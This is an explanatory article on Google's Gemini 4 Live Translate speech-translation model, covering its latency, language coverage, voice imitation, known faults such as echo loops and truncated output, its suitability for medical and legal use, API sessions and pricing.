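Suppose one person asks a question. The other waits for the end of the translation, thinks for half a second and gives an answer lasting three seconds. Assume also that the final word of each translation lags by the average amount, that it takes 0.4 seconds to say, and that the model is equally fast in both directions. Counting from the end of the question, the person who asked it would wait this long:

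| Time until the person who asked hears | Gemini 3.5 Live Translate | Gemini 4 Live Translate |
|---|---|---|
| the first sound of the answer | 8.1 seconds | 7.5 seconds |
| the start of its last word | 11.9 seconds | 13.5 seconds |

The new model starts translating sooner, but its words lag further behind the speaker's. The faster start makes up for that lag only until the answer begins, and the complete exchange takes 1.6 seconds longer than with the previous model. These figures are estimated from averages, and a model that catches up when the speaker stops would do better. But they show why a translated conversation doesn't feel like an ordinary one even when the start delay is under two seconds.

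GeekRadar suggests that an early first sound is still useful in a short exchange because it tells the listener that the phone is picking up the other speaker. Without it, people may repeat themselves and give the translator more to translate. For longer instructions, the important delay is the one before the listener hears the word that changes their meaning. If a hotel clerk says, "Take the first street on the right, no, sorry, the second," a guest may set off before the correction arrives. GeekRadar advises waiting for the last translated phrase before answering.

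### What the test leaves out

If the model can translate from any of 70 languages into any other, it covers 4,830 pairs (70 × 69), counting each direction separately. Google may have chosen its 12 pairs because they are difficult, popular or well supplied with test material. The average would differ depending on which criterion it used, but none of these averages would predict the result for a language with little recorded speech to learn from.

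The test also doesn't establish how well the model performs in all conditions. In its August model card for the June model, Google DeepMind warned of trouble with background noise, non-native accents, similar languages and rapid switching between languages. Misidentifying the language can ruin the translation of a whole passage, but such errors would barely affect the average if most segments were clear recordings of one person speaking one language.

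Phones and networks add further delay. If a mobile connection adds 0.1 seconds and wireless headphones add 0.2, the start delay rises from 1.83 to 2.13 seconds. The same 0.3 seconds would apply to the June model, so the improvement would remain. A weak signal is worse than a slow connection because the audio may arrive late or in bursts, and the app has to hold some back to play it smoothly.

Averages over segments also reveal little about the worst moments or about long sessions. A lag of four seconds on most words and twelve on a few would bother a listener more than a constant five, even though the average could be lower. If each segment is short, the test restarts before a delay can build up, as it might in an hour-long speech.

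Independent tests would help answer these questions, but the launch coverage contained none. There was also little evidence for the previous model in June. Google DeepMind's model card described the measurements without giving results, and Google quoted praise for the model's low latency from companies that had tried it early, including LiveKit and CJ ENM. Another early partner, the ride-hailing company Grab, was testing the June model on calls between drivers and travellers. Measurements from those calls would be much closer to everyday use than Google's 1,500 segments, because the calls involve traffic noise, mobile networks and people who need an answer quickly.

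Other researchers could run their own recordings through the Gemini Live API, but their scores might not be exactly comparable because Google DeepMind evaluated the June model with its own internal versions of the benchmarks. An outside test would also need people who speak both languages to judge the translations, and listeners who speak only the target language to answer questions about what they heard, such as which street to take or when the boat gets back. If the listeners could answer correctly, the translation would have worked, whatever its automated score.

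## Which languages does it cover, and whose voice does the listener hear?

Google says Gemini 4 Live Translate covers more than 70 languages, the same figure it gave for the model's predecessor. Google's developer guide to that earlier model, from June, lists 78 entries, but two are for Chinese and two for Portuguese, so the list covers 76 languages. Google's reference page for cloud customers, which gives a release date of August 2026, has the same list. McNeal mentions no additions or removals in December, so the new model's list is probably similar.

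### What is on the list

The June list includes the most widely spoken languages, among them English, Chinese, Hindi, Spanish, Arabic, French and Bengali. It also includes 22 of the European Union's 24 official languages (all but Irish and Maltese) and 12 of the 22 languages listed in India's constitution. It has Hausa but not Yoruba or Igbo, the other two of Nigeria's three largest languages. It also lacks Pashto and Odia.

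The list includes Icelandic, which has fewer than half a million speakers, but not Yoruba, Igbo, Pashto or Odia, which each have tens of millions. Google clearly didn't choose the languages by number of speakers. The amount of recorded speech and written text in each language is a likelier explanation, though the guide gives no criteria.

A single entry can cover very different kinds of speech. Arabic has one entry, although a Moroccan and an Iraqi may struggle to understand each other. The two Chinese entries differ in whether they use simplified or traditional characters, which affects the transcript but doesn't identify a spoken language. People in Hong Kong write in traditional characters and mostly speak Cantonese, which has no entry of its own. Anyone who needs Cantonese or Moroccan Arabic can test the model on a recording first.

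The guide describes translation "between" these languages and doesn't list source and target languages separately. This implies that each language can be either the source or the target, but not that it works equally well as both.

### The 2,000 language pairs

Google has often quoted the number of language pairs as well. In December 2025, Xu and Sainath's *Improved Gemini audio models for powerful voice interactions* announced live translation "in over 70 languages and 2000 language pairs" for an earlier model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Native Audio. Google DeepMind's product page, *Live dialogue*, repeats both numbers for the June model, but McNeal reports only the number of languages for it.

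The number of pairs follows from the number of languages. Each of n languages can pair with n − 1 others, and multiplying the two counts every pair twice, once from each side. The number of pairs is therefore:

n × (n − 1) / 2

| Languages | Pairs | Directed pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 46 | 1,035 | 2,070 |
| 64 | 2,016 | 4,032 |
| 70 | 2,415 | 4,830 |
| 76 | 2,850 | 5,700 |

Seventy languages make 2,415 pairs, so Google's figure of 2,000 looks like a cautious rounding. But if Google counted each direction separately, full coverage would be 4,830 pairs, and 2,000 is less than half of that. A system that understood 70 languages but could speak only 29 of them would have 29 × 69 = 2,001 directed pairs. The pair count therefore doesn't prove that every language works in both directions. The guide's single list of languages is better evidence that they do.

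Large pair counts are also less impressive than they sound, because adding one language to a list of 70 adds 70 pairs, even if the model handles the new language badly.

### Languages with little training data

Google's 12 test pairs covered at most 24 languages, so at least 46 of any 70 languages were not tested. The number untested is probably higher, because all three pairs that GeekRadar names include English. If all 12 do, the test covered at most 13 languages.

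Independent researchers also test few language pairs. *Hearing to Translate* (2025) compared 21 systems on 16 benchmarks, including noisy, hesitant and very long speech, but covered only 13 pairs. It found that cascades were the most reliable overall, and that language models that take in speech directly matched them only in some settings. The study tested translation into text and is a year older than Gemini 4 Live Translate, so its ranking may no longer hold. But a cascade's translation stage can learn from written translations, which are much easier to find than translated speech, and this could matter for smaller languages.

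The training procedure for Google's 2025 system shows why smaller languages are difficult. Misiunas and Ablavatski write that the team gathered recordings for a language pair, some of them machine-generated, and kept those with one speaker and a suitable noise level. A speech recogniser transcribed each recording, and another program matched the text to the audio and discarded clips it could not match. A translation system translated the rest, and automated filters checked the results.

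Most of these tools also need training data, so a shortage gets worse at each stage. Suppose Google starts with 1,000 hours of speech in one language and 50 in another. If each of three stages keeps 90% of the first language's audio, 729 hours remain. If weaker tools keep only 50% of the second language's audio at each stage, about 6 hours remain. The ratio between the two, initially 20 to 1, is now more than 100 to 1. These percentages are invented, but the gap widens whenever the tools for the language with less data are worse than those for the other.

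A general model such as Gemini can make up for some of this. There are hardly any recordings of Icelandic speech with a spoken Zulu translation, for example, but a model that has learned each language separately may still be able to translate between them. Xu and Sainath attribute the 2025 model's wide coverage to this general multilingual knowledge. That explains how Google can offer thousands of pairs without collecting data for each, but it isn't evidence that the translations are good. GeekRadar reports no score for any individual language.

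### Detecting the language

In the Google Translate app, the visitor on the Chicago boat can choose the guide's language or let the app detect it. Developers using the June model could set only the target language, which defaulted to English, and the model detected the source language from the audio.

A cascade often has to identify the language first to choose a speech recogniser. If it chooses the Portuguese recogniser for a Spanish speaker, every later stage works from a faulty transcript. A direct model can translate without first identifying the language. Google's guide accordingly says that when the June model misidentifies a language, the error should affect only the transcript of the original speech and leave the translation accurate. Google DeepMind's August model card lists the same weakness but does not say that the translation should remain accurate.

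Automatic detection also lets one session handle several source languages. If the guide speaks English and a passenger asks a question in Spanish, the visitor hears both in Hindi without touching the phone. Xu and Sainath call this continuous listening.

A passenger might also speak Hindi, which needs no translation. By default, the June model stayed silent when speech was already in the target language, but developers could set it to repeat that speech. The default works on the boat, where the visitor can hear the passenger directly. Someone following a meeting only through the translated audio would need the repetition to avoid missing everything said in Hindi. The guide doesn't explain what happens when a speaker mixes the two languages in one sentence, as many Hindi speakers do with English.

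Conversation needs translation in both directions, but each session of the June model had only one target language. A developer could open two sessions and send both the same audio. One translates into Hindi and stays silent for Hindi speech, while the other does the same for English, so only one should speak at a time. A meeting in English, Hindi and Polish would need three sessions to cover all six translation directions. In principle, 70 sessions would cover all 4,830 directions among 70 languages.

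If the Hindi translation plays through a loudspeaker, the microphone may pick it up, and the session that translates into English may translate it back. GeekRadar reports that Google has improved how the new model handles such echoes.

The 2025 version of the app avoided some of this overlap by delaying the translation in one direction. In Xu and Sainath's example, an English speaker hears the other person's Hindi translated into English through headphones as it is spoken, but the phone plays the Hindi translation of the English speaker's words aloud only after they have finished.

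### Keeping the way a person speaks

Google said both earlier models preserve a speaker's intonation (the rise and fall of the voice during a sentence), pacing (its speed and pauses) and pitch (how high or low it is).

Suppose the guide's voice averages 120 vibrations a second and rises to 180 at the end of a question. A translated voice that averages 200 and rises to 300 keeps the intonation, because both voices rise by half, but not the pitch. A translated voice that goes from 120 to 180 keeps both. It could still sound like a different person, because the sound of a voice also depends on the shape of the speaker's throat and mouth.

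When Google launched the 2025 headphone version, it said that keeping these features makes it easier to follow who said what. All the translations play through the same headphones, so if every speaker had the same flat voice, the visitor couldn't tell the guide's answer from a passenger's question.

The model can't simply copy the speaker's intonation from moment to moment, because the translated words may come in a different order. In "I *lost* the key at the hotel", the speaker stresses the second word to make clear that nobody stole the key. In the German translation, "Ich habe den Schlüssel im Hotel verloren", the stress belongs on the last word, "verloren". Stressing the second word, "habe", would sound odd. In Mandarin, pitch also distinguishes words ("mā" means "mother" and "mǎ" means "horse"), so a translator has to convey surprise or doubt without turning one word into another.

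Intonation can affect the translation. In Spanish, "El puente es viejo" means "The bridge is old", but with a rising voice it means "Is the bridge old?" The rise comes near the end, while the English question begins with "Is". A simultaneous translator has to either wait for the rise or start with "The bridge is old" and try to turn it into a question through intonation.

Matching the guide's pace also makes it harder for the model to keep up when the translation is longer than the original, because it can't speak faster to catch up.

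### Copying the voice itself

McNeal reports Google's claim that Gemini 4 Live Translate has the "highest speaker similarity" of the systems Google compared, along with consistent voice output. Speaker similarity concerns whether the translation sounds like the same person, so it covers more than intonation and pace. Google's guide to the June model had already used the term "voice replication" and warned that the results could be inconsistent.

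Researchers commonly measure speaker similarity with a neural network trained to recognise people by their voices. The network turns each recording into a list of numbers, and a formula compares the lists:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Here a is the list for the original voice and b is the list for the translated one. The top line multiplies the numbers in the same position and adds up the results, and the bottom line adjusts for how large the numbers are. Real lists have hundreds of numbers, but this example uses two. If the guide's voice gives (3, 4) and the translated voice gives (4, 3), the similarity is (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96. A translated voice of (4, −3) would score 0. McNeal doesn't say which measure Google used or what the model scored. Even the highest-scoring voice in a comparison could be one that the guide's friends wouldn't recognise.

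Consistency is separate from resemblance to the speaker. A system that used the same stock voice for everyone would be perfectly consistent but would sound like almost none of the speakers. One that imitated the guide well for a minute and then shifted towards another voice would be inconsistent, a problem Google DeepMind calls voice drift.

Starting to translate sooner makes it harder to imitate the speaker's voice. The new model has typically heard less than two seconds of a new speaker when it starts to speak Hindi, while the June model had heard more than three. According to Google's guide, the June model could assign the wrong gender because of how the speech began, which suggests that its output voice was set early. If the new model does sound more like the speaker, it does so with less audio at the start.

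A convincing copy of a speaker's voice can also mislead people who hear a recording later, because the speaker may not know the language in the recording. Google said in June that it marks all audio from its models with SynthID, a signal that people can't hear but software can detect.

### The 2,000 selectable voices

Google is also adding more than 2,000 preset voices for developers, which McNeal reports are for both Gemini 4 Live and Gemini 4 Live Translate. This figure is unrelated to the 2,000 language pairs. Developers pick these ready-made voices from a list, so they aren't based on the voice of the person speaking.

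A conversational model needs a preset voice because it has no original speaker to imitate. A translator can use one instead of imitating the speaker. A museum might want every tour to have the same clear voice, whichever guide is working that day, while someone calling a grandparent would probably prefer to sound like themselves. The June guide lists no setting for choosing a voice, so preset voices appear to be a new option for translation. McNeal doesn't explain whether a preset voice still follows the speaker's intonation and pace. In principle it could, just as an actor can repeat someone's sentence in a different voice with the same excitement and pauses.

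McNeal lists two other voice features only for Gemini 4 Live. Developers get custom voice replication, and the Gemini app gets voices with local accents from the United States, the United Kingdom, India, Indonesia, South Korea and Brazil. A visitor using the Translate app on the boat shouldn't expect to choose an Indian accent for the guide.

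## Where does it go wrong, and when should it not be relied on?

People shouldn't rely on Gemini 4 Live Translate alone when one wrong word could do serious harm, as with a drug dose or a witness statement, because listeners may not notice a mistake that sounds fluent.

Most evidence about specific faults concerns the June model, Gemini 3.5 Live Translate. Google published a model card for the new model on 2 December, but TrustList's summary of it lists no limitations. The two models share a base, so the older faults are worth checking for, though the new model may not have all of them.

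### The limitations Google lists

Google DeepMind warns in both its June card for Gemini 3.5 Live Translate and the August update that the translated voice can be inconsistent. It may change after a long pause, or stay the same when several people speak in quick succession. If a doctor asks about allergies and hears the patient's "yes" and a relative's "no" translated in the same voice, the doctor can't tell who gave which answer.

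The June card also warned that the voice might change gender. Google DeepMind's August card omits this warning without explanation. Google may have fixed the problem, or it may have decided that the general warning about inconsistent voices covers it.

According to both cards, the model can struggle to identify a language when the speaker has a non-native accent, when two languages are similar, or when people switch rapidly between languages. These difficulties can coincide, for example when a Brazilian passenger asks a question in Spanish, since the passenger probably has a Portuguese accent and the two languages are similar. Speakers of languages that Google doesn't cover, such as Yoruba, may have to use English, possibly with an accent that the model handles less well.

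Google designed the June model to filter out background noise, but some may get through, according to the cards. Other people's speech is probably harder to remove than an engine's noise, because it resembles what the model is supposed to translate. If two passengers are chatting behind the visitor on the Chicago boat, the visitor may hear parts of their conversation in Hindi.

The August card adds that the model's knowledge ends in January 2025. The new model may have the same cutoff, since it also builds mainly on Gemini 3 Pro. If so, it could have trouble with names that became common later, such as the name of a new medicine. Developers couldn't give the June model a list of such names, because Google's guide says it took no instructions.

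The same card warns that two transcription models built on Gemini 3 Pro may hallucinate, meaning they may write words nobody said. For the translator's limitations, it refers readers to the Gemini 3 Pro card.

### Faults in longer sessions

Developers on Google's forum have reported further problems with the June model. These are individual reports, and a bug in a developer's own software can look like a fault in the model. But some describe problems in long sessions, which tests on separate segments may miss.

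*Field report* describes the output voice drifting during a session. The post is by a team that was building a service to translate church services from Spanish into English, in sessions of 60 to 90 minutes. The team also tried to fix the voice with a setting, but the system ignored it without giving an error. The team rechecked its findings on 1 and 2 July 2026, using audio from real sermons. A congregation could probably still follow the sermon, but some listeners might think a different person had started to speak.

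Another developer set Spanish as the target language but sometimes got English, according to *gemini-3.5-live-translate-preview intermittently outputs English instead of configured target language*. English was the default, so the system may occasionally have lost the setting. This fault makes the translation unusable but is unlikely to mislead anyone, because a listener expecting Spanish will notice immediately.

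### How a translator can end up translating itself

Suppose the guide and the visitor put a phone between them and play the translations through its loudspeaker. The phone runs one session that translates into Hindi and another that translates into English. Without protection against echo, the following can happen:

1. The guide says in English that the bridge opens at noon.
2. The Hindi session translates the sentence, and the loudspeaker plays it.
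3. The microphone picks up the Hindi from the loudspeaker.
4. The English session treats this as something the visitor said and translates it back into English.
5. The loudspeaker plays the English, the microphone picks that up too, and the Hindi session translates it again.

With a start delay of 1.83 seconds in each direction, a new Hindi copy could begin every 3.66 seconds. Each translation can introduce another mistake, and the copies may drown out what people are saying.

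A single session translating into Hindi is less vulnerable, because by default it should ignore its own Hindi. But if a developer had set the June model to repeat speech in the target language, it could repeat its own output. Google calls that setting "echo", though it has nothing to do with loudspeakers.

Google's conversational products have had similar loops. Keverenge (2026) reports in *Gemini on your Google Home talking to itself?* that Gemini Live on some Google Home devices picked up its own voice, interrupted itself and got stuck. Some users got duplicate timers after the device picked up its own confirmation. Google acknowledged the bug in September 2026 and began rolling out improvements.

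Phone calls can create an echo even without a loudspeaker. A post on Google's developer forum, *Gemini Live API*, describes telephone carriers that send the model's speech back to it along with the caller's. The system mistakes the returned speech for the caller's, so the model interrupts itself and the transcript attributes its words to the caller. The post is about conversational use, but in a translated call the same fault could attribute one person's words to the other.

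The usual remedy is echo cancellation. The phone already has a copy of the sound it is playing, so software can estimate how that sound reaches the microphone and subtract it:

cleaned sound = m(t) − a × p(t − d)

Here m(t) is the sound at the microphone at time t, and p is the sound from the loudspeaker. The delay d is the time that sound takes to reach the microphone, and a is the fraction of its strength that remains when it arrives. If the true fraction is 0.50 and the software estimates 0.45, it removes nine tenths of the echo and leaves one tenth. A real room is harder because sound also bounces off the walls, and each reflection has its own delay and strength. These delays and strengths all change when someone moves the phone.

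Google says the new model handles echo better. *Google launches Gemini 4 Live and Gemini 4 Live Translate* (TestingCatalog, 2026) reports that automatic echo reduction stops the model from translating its own playback on loudspeakers and wearable devices, while GeekRadar reports only that it makes this less likely. Neither gives a measurement or explains the method, which could be echo cancellation, training the model to ignore its own speech, or both. Headphones are still safer because they keep most of the translated sound away from the microphone.

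### Mistakes that are hard to take back

A negation that comes late can reverse the meaning of a whole sentence. For example, a doctor might tell a patient in German, "Nehmen Sie diese Tabletten heute Abend nicht." This means "Don't take these tablets this evening", but "nicht" ("not") is the last word.

At 0.4 seconds a word, "nicht" ends after 2.8 seconds. A translator that starts after 1.83 seconds has heard only "Nehmen Sie diese Tabletten" and part of "heute", so it might begin with "Take these tablets". If it notices the mistake as soon as "nicht" ends, it can finish the word it is saying and add, "no, don't take these tablets this evening". The table compares this with waiting for the whole German sentence, ignoring computing time and assuming that each English word also takes 0.4 seconds:

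| | Waits for "nicht" | Starts early, then corrects itself |
|---|---|---|
| English starts | 2.80 seconds | 1.83 seconds |
| Patient starts to hear "don't" | 2.80 seconds | 3.43 seconds |
| English ends | 5.20 seconds | 5.83 seconds |

The early start shortens the silence by almost a second, but the most important word comes 0.63 seconds later. The patient also hears the opposite instruction first, and can't tell whether the translator made a mistake or the doctor changed their mind.

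Without a correction, the patient hears "Take these tablets this evening", an ordinary thing for a doctor to say. The launch coverage doesn't mention whether Gemini 4 Live Translate corrects itself aloud. If its longer word lag comes from waiting for more context, Gemini 4 should make this kind of mistake less often than the June model did.

When the model translates from English into German, losing the end of a sentence can reverse its meaning. For example, if a doctor tells a patient not to take the tablets, the model may correctly put "nicht" at the end of the German sentence. If the audio then stops one word early, the patient hears an instruction to take them.

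A developer reported that the June model cut off the ends of its spoken translations, in *gemini-3.5-live-translate-preview consistently truncates the last words of translated audio output*. The translated text was often complete or nearly complete when the audio was not, and the developer received no signal that the model had been interrupted. This is only one report, and the new model may not have the fault, but it is a good reason to show the transcript on screen, where the patient could read words missing from the audio.

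### Medicine, law and public services

GeekRadar's account of Google's test doesn't give separate results for medical, legal or official conversations, and the launch coverage doesn't describe any trial in a hospital, court or government office.

With a test of this size, even a perfect result would leave considerable doubt about how often the model makes a serious mistake, such as dropping a negation. Suppose the model translates n independent sentences without a serious error. At 95% confidence, its true error rate could still be as high as about:

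p = 3 / n

This comes from solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives the error rate at which a perfect result would occur only 5% of the time. At 150 words a minute, a 15-minute medical consultation contains about 150 sentences of 15 words. If each test segment were one sentence, a perfect result would leave these possibilities open:

| Error-free sentences in the test | Highest plausible error rate | Chance of a serious error in one consultation at that rate |
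|---|---|---|
| 125 (one language pair, if Google divided the segments evenly) | 2.4% | 97% |
| 1,500 (all 12 pairs) | 0.2% | 26% |

The true rate could be much lower than these limits. But the test would need about 45,000 sentences without a serious error to bring the last figure down to 1%. A hospital might learn more from a smaller trial in which bilingual staff record the errors and check whether doctors and patients notice them in time.

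Court interpreting also depends on details that might not matter to a general listener. A translator that shortens "I think I saw him" to "I saw him" to catch up with the speaker makes the witness sound more certain, which changes the testimony. A human interpreter can ask the witness to repeat an unclear answer, which the June model could not do.

The model is much better suited to a tour, a restaurant or a question about a train platform than to a medical appointment, because a mistake there usually does little harm and people often notice it quickly. In an emergency, using it may also be better than waiting for an interpreter. Speakers can reduce the risk by using short sentences, pausing after each one and writing down numbers. A doctor can also ask the patient to repeat an instruction. If the answer doesn't match, the doctor knows that something has gone wrong, but this check isn't perfect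 because the answer goes through the translator too.

### Safety checks and the watermark

The cards for the June model describe automated and human evaluations during development and a safety review before release. The August card also mentions red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model behave badly. Neither gives results. IT之家's *谷歌发布Gemini 4 Live系列语音模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, says Google has published safety details in the new models' cards but doesn't repeat them.

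Google DeepMind also assessed the June model under its Frontier Safety Framework, which sets thresholds for abilities that could lead to severe harm, such as helping someone carry out a cyberattack. It relied on tests of more capable Gemini models, using Gemini 3.1 Pro with Deep Think (a mode for harder reasoning) in June, and Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.7 Flash in August. None of them reached the thresholds, so Google DeepMind concluded that the translator was unlikely to either. This is reasonable evidence about dangerous abilities, but not about translation accuracy, such as whether the translator gets a drug dose right.

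Google DeepMind refers readers to the Gemini 3 Pro card for its safety policies, but rules for a general-purpose model may not suit a translator. If a witness repeats a threat in court, the translation has to include it, even though a chatbot could refuse to write it. Neither card for the June model explains how it handles such speech.

IT之家 reports that all audio from Gemini 4 Live and Gemini 4 Live Translate carries SynthID, Google's inaudible watermark. The watermark can help show that AI produced a recording. It doesn't show whether the translation is accurate, and the transcript can't carry an audio watermark. To settle a dispute about what a witness said, a court would need a recording of the original speech.

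TestingCatalog says that only developers with Tier 3 projects in the Gemini API can use custom voice replication, and that Google requires verified spoken consent. The launch coverage mentions no consent check for the translator, which imitates the voice of whoever is speaking. Someone could therefore play it a politician's speech and record a translation in a similar voice, though the recording would carry the watermark.

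### What happens to recorded speech

An app that uses the Gemini Live API sends the speaker's voice to Google. The cards for the June model don't specify how long Google keeps the audio or whether it uses the audio for training. They refer developers to the API's terms of service, and the August card also refers to separate terms for Google Cloud, so the rules may depend on which service an app uses. The company behind the app may also keep recordings and transcripts, so a clinic would need to check both Google's terms and the company's before using the app with patients.

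Continuous listening is also a problem because the microphone can pick up people who haven't agreed to use the app. In a waiting room, it may send Google another patient's conversation with a receptionist. A quiet private room would protect other patients' privacy and reduce the background noise the model has to filter out.

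## Where can people and developers use it, and what does it cost?

By 6 December 2026, Google was rolling out Gemini 4 Live Translate in the Google Translate app and to some Google Meet subscribers. Developers could use it through Google AI Studio and the Gemini Live API. Google's smart glasses were due to go on sale in the United States on 10 December. The launch coverage doesn't give a clear price for the new model. At the June model's price, a developer would pay about $2.21 to translate a one-hour talk into one language.

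### Google Translate

The rollout in the Translate app began on 2 December on Android and iOS, and was still under way two days later, according to GeekRadar. It is worldwide, but Aubard notes that Google has given no timetable by country. For a while, two people in the same place may have different versions of the model.

The Live translate tab was in the app before December, so its presence doesn't prove that a phone is using the new model. A shorter wait before the first translated sound is only weak evidence, because the mobile connection and headphones also add delay. The app is free, and Google's per-minute prices apply only to developers.

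### Google Meet

McNeal reports that the new model is available in Google Meet to Google AI subscribers, who pay for one of Google's personal AI plans. Customers of Gemini for Business and Workspace, Google's office software for organisations, have to wait a little longer.

Other reports are less clear about the rollout order. Faisal lists eligible Google AI and Workspace subscribers together, and 凤凰网科技 says the upgrade is still to come for both groups. The reports are compatible if Google is starting with personal subscribers and adding organisations later. None gives a date for Workspace or explains whether everyone on a call needs a subscription. A company planning a multilingual meeting in December should therefore make a test call first, using the accounts that will be in the meeting.

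### Smart glasses

Faisal reports that Google developed the glasses with the eyewear brands Warby Parker and Gentle Monster, and that live translation will work on them in the United States and South Korea from launch. McNeal listed "intelligent eyewear" among the places where the translator was available on 2 December, eight days before the glasses' US sale date. McNeal was probably describing Google's launch plan, since no report mentions a customer using the translator on the glasses.

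Kowalski (2026), in *Gemini 4 Live Starts Rolling Out*, reports that the glasses work only with US and South Korean accounts, so a French tourist who bought a pair in Chicago might be unable to use them. An American in Paris would have an eligible account, but Faisal describes the translation feature as available in particular countries, so it might not work there. The visitor on the boat can avoid the problem by using the Translate app with ordinary headphones.

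### Access for developers

At launch, Google made the new translator available to developers in Google AI Studio, a website where they can try a model before building an app around it, and through the Gemini Live API, which connects their own apps to the model. For the June model, Google also published an example app that developers can copy and adapt.

Larger organisations often use Google's enterprise service, Agent Platform (formerly Vertex AI). Google offers enterprise customers dedicated support, extra security and compliance features, and discounts for heavy use. The June translator reached this platform in August 2026, but there is no report of Gemini 4 Live Translate arriving there. Its conversational counterpart, Gemini 4 Live, was also missing shortly after launch. *Gemini 4 Live stojí třetinu ceny OpenAI* (AI Founders, 2026), a Czech article, reports that the platform's Live API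 page didn't list it on 3 December and still recommended Gemini 3.8 Live.

Google DeepMind lists the June translator as generally available, but Google's enterprise documentation lists it as a preview, and the model's technical name ends in "preview". This matters to businesses because Google warns that preview models may change and may have tighter limits on use. The enterprise documentation also lists only "global" availability, so a hospital that has to keep patients' speech within one country would need to ask Google where it processes the audio.

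### One translation session

Google's documentation for Gemini 3.5 Live Translate describes a session in detail. Gemini 4 Live Translate uses the same API, so its sessions probably work similarly, but its settings and limits may differ.

If the boat company builds its own app to translate the guide into Hindi, the app first opens a WebSocket, a connection that stays open and lets both sides send data at any time. An ordinary web request ends after one response, so sending each 100 milliseconds of speech separately would take 36,000 requests an hour.

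When it opens the connection, the app names the model and asks for audio in return. It also sends the translation settings, which Google lists as follows:

| Setting | What it controls | Value for the boat |
|---|---|---|
| `target_language_code` | The language the listener hears | `hi` for Hindi (the default is `en`, English) |
| `echo_target_language` | Whether the model repeats speech that is already in the target language | `False` (the default) |
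| `input_audio_transcription` | A transcript of the original speech | Optional |
| `output_audio_transcription` | A transcript of the translation | Optional |

Some languages need a more specific code, such as `pt-BR` for Brazilian Portuguese and `pt-PT` for European Portuguese. The app in Google's example sets the target language when it connects, so switching from Hindi to Tamil during the tour would probably require a new session.

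The app then streams the guide's speech as uncompressed audio. Each measurement of the sound wave is a 16-bit number, which takes up two bytes. The translation comes back in the same form but with more measurements per second:

| | Speech sent to Google | Translation received |
|---|---|---|
| Measurements per second | 16,000 | 24,000 |
| Channels | 1 (mono) | 1 (mono) |
| Data for 100 milliseconds | 3,200 bytes | 4,800 bytes |
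| Data for one hour of continuous sound | 115 megabytes | 173 megabytes |

An hour of continuous translation therefore uses about 288 megabytes, plus a little for the transcripts and the connection itself. Translating into five languages takes five sessions, and if a laptop at the venue runs them all, it has to upload the same speech five times. The laptop could instead send the speech once to the developer's server, which would open the five sessions.

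Google warns that the wrong sampling rate can shift the pitch of the audio. If a microphone takes 48,000 measurements a second but the app labels the audio as 16,000, the model receives each second of speech as three seconds, at a third of the original pitch. Playback can go wrong too. If the app plays the translation at 16,000 measurements a second instead of 24,000, a minute of Hindi lasts a minute and a half, and the visitor falls further behind the guide throughout the tour.

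The app has to send speech and receive the translation at the same time. Otherwise, the listener would have to wait until the end of the talk to hear any of the translation, even though the model translates as it goes along. The incoming messages can contain translated audio, a piece of the original transcript or a piece of the translated transcript. The app plays the audio through the headphones and can show the text on the screen.

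The app also has to wait before closing the connection. The translation lags behind the speaker, so if the app disconnected as soon as the guide stopped talking, the visitor could miss about the last 12 words.

### How long a session can last

The new model's card lists slightly lower token limits than the June model's 131,072 for input and 65,536 for output. They may be the same limits, rounded, because the June figures are exactly 128 and 64 times 1,024.

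On its price page, Google counts 25 tokens for each second of audio. At that rate, the June model's input limit covers about 87 minutes of speech (131,072 ÷ 25 = 5,243 seconds), and its output limit covers about 44 minutes. If the output limit applies to a whole session, a continuous translation would reach it before the end of a one-hour talk. Google doesn't specify on the model's reference page whether it does.

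A time limit may end the session sooner. AI Founders reports a 15-minute limit on audio-only sessions with Gemini 4 Live, citing OrcaRouter, a service that connects developers to AI models. If the translator has the same limit, a one-hour talk needs four sessions.

Listeners could notice a change each time a new session starts. The model would have to pick up the speaker's voice again, and it might translate a name differently because it no longer had the earlier speech. A developer can make the change less obvious by opening the next session a few seconds early and switching to it when the speaker pauses.

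### What the translator can't do

The June translator cannot call outside software. If a customer phones a delivery company and reads out an order number, for example, the translator can only repeat the number in the other language, whereas a conversational model connected to the company's records could look up the order and answer.

The app can get around this by passing the transcript to a separate program, which finds the order while the translation continues. The company's employee then hears the customer in translation and sees the order on the screen. However, a mistake in the transcribed number would bring up the wrong order.

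Keeping a translator simple avoids confusion between the model's own speech and the translation. TestingCatalog reports that when a request to Gemini 4 Live requires several outside tools, the model acknowledges the user and keeps talking while the tools run. This is helpful in an assistant, but someone listening to a translator might think the other person had said "Let me check that for you."

The June translator also has no thinking mode, in which a model works through a problem before or while it answers. According to AI Founders, Gemini 4 Live has four thinking levels. The default, minimal, responds fastest. The low, medium and high levels add reasoning in the background, and Google recommends them for calls in which outside tools take several seconds. With the extra reasoning of the high level, Gemini 4 Live cost $4.15 an hour on a demanding test cited by AI Founders, about three times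 the $1.38 charge for audio alone.

The June translator didn't have adjustable thinking, so developers couldn't choose a slower, more careful mode for a contract negotiation and a faster one for small talk. The new translator probably lacks it too, since the launch coverage mentions adjustable thinking only for Gemini 4 Live.

The June translator doesn't support caching or batch processing, which lower costs on some other Gemini models. Caching reduces the price of reused input, and batch processing halves the price of work that isn't urgent. A university that wants to translate a recorded lecture therefore can't get the batch discount, even if it doesn't need the result until the next day.

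### The price

TestingCatalog says that both new models are rolling out "at unchanged Gemini 3.8 Live rates". AI Founders gives those rates as $0.005 per minute of audio sent and $0.018 per minute received, or $0.023 in total. But Gemini 3.8 Live is a conversational model, and the June translator cost more. If the same rates do apply to the new translator, Google has cut the price of translation by about 37%.

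The other reports don't confirm a price cut. Faisal mentions unchanged prices only when describing Gemini 4 Live, and AI Founders also covers only that model. TrustList notes that the model card gives no price. The safest figures for a budget are therefore the ones Google listed for Gemini 3.5 Live Translate in August 2026, which were $3.50 per million tokens of input audio and $21 per million tokens of translated audio.

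A one-hour talk contains 60 × 60 × 25 = 90,000 tokens. If the translation is as long as the talk, the cost for one target language is:

90,000 × ($3.50 + $21) / 1,000,000 = $2.205

Five target languages need five sessions, which multiplies both charges by five:

| One-hour talk | One target language | Five target languages |
|---|---|---|
| Speech sent to the model | $0.32 | $1.58 |
| Translated speech | $1.89 | $9.45 |
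| **Total at the June translator's price** | **$2.21** | **$11.03** |
| Total if the rates for Gemini 3.8 Live apply | $1.38 | $6.90 |

At the June price, translating a three-day conference with eight hours of talks a day into five languages would cost about $265. That is Google's charge for the model, and the organiser would also have to pay for the app and any server that distributes the audio.

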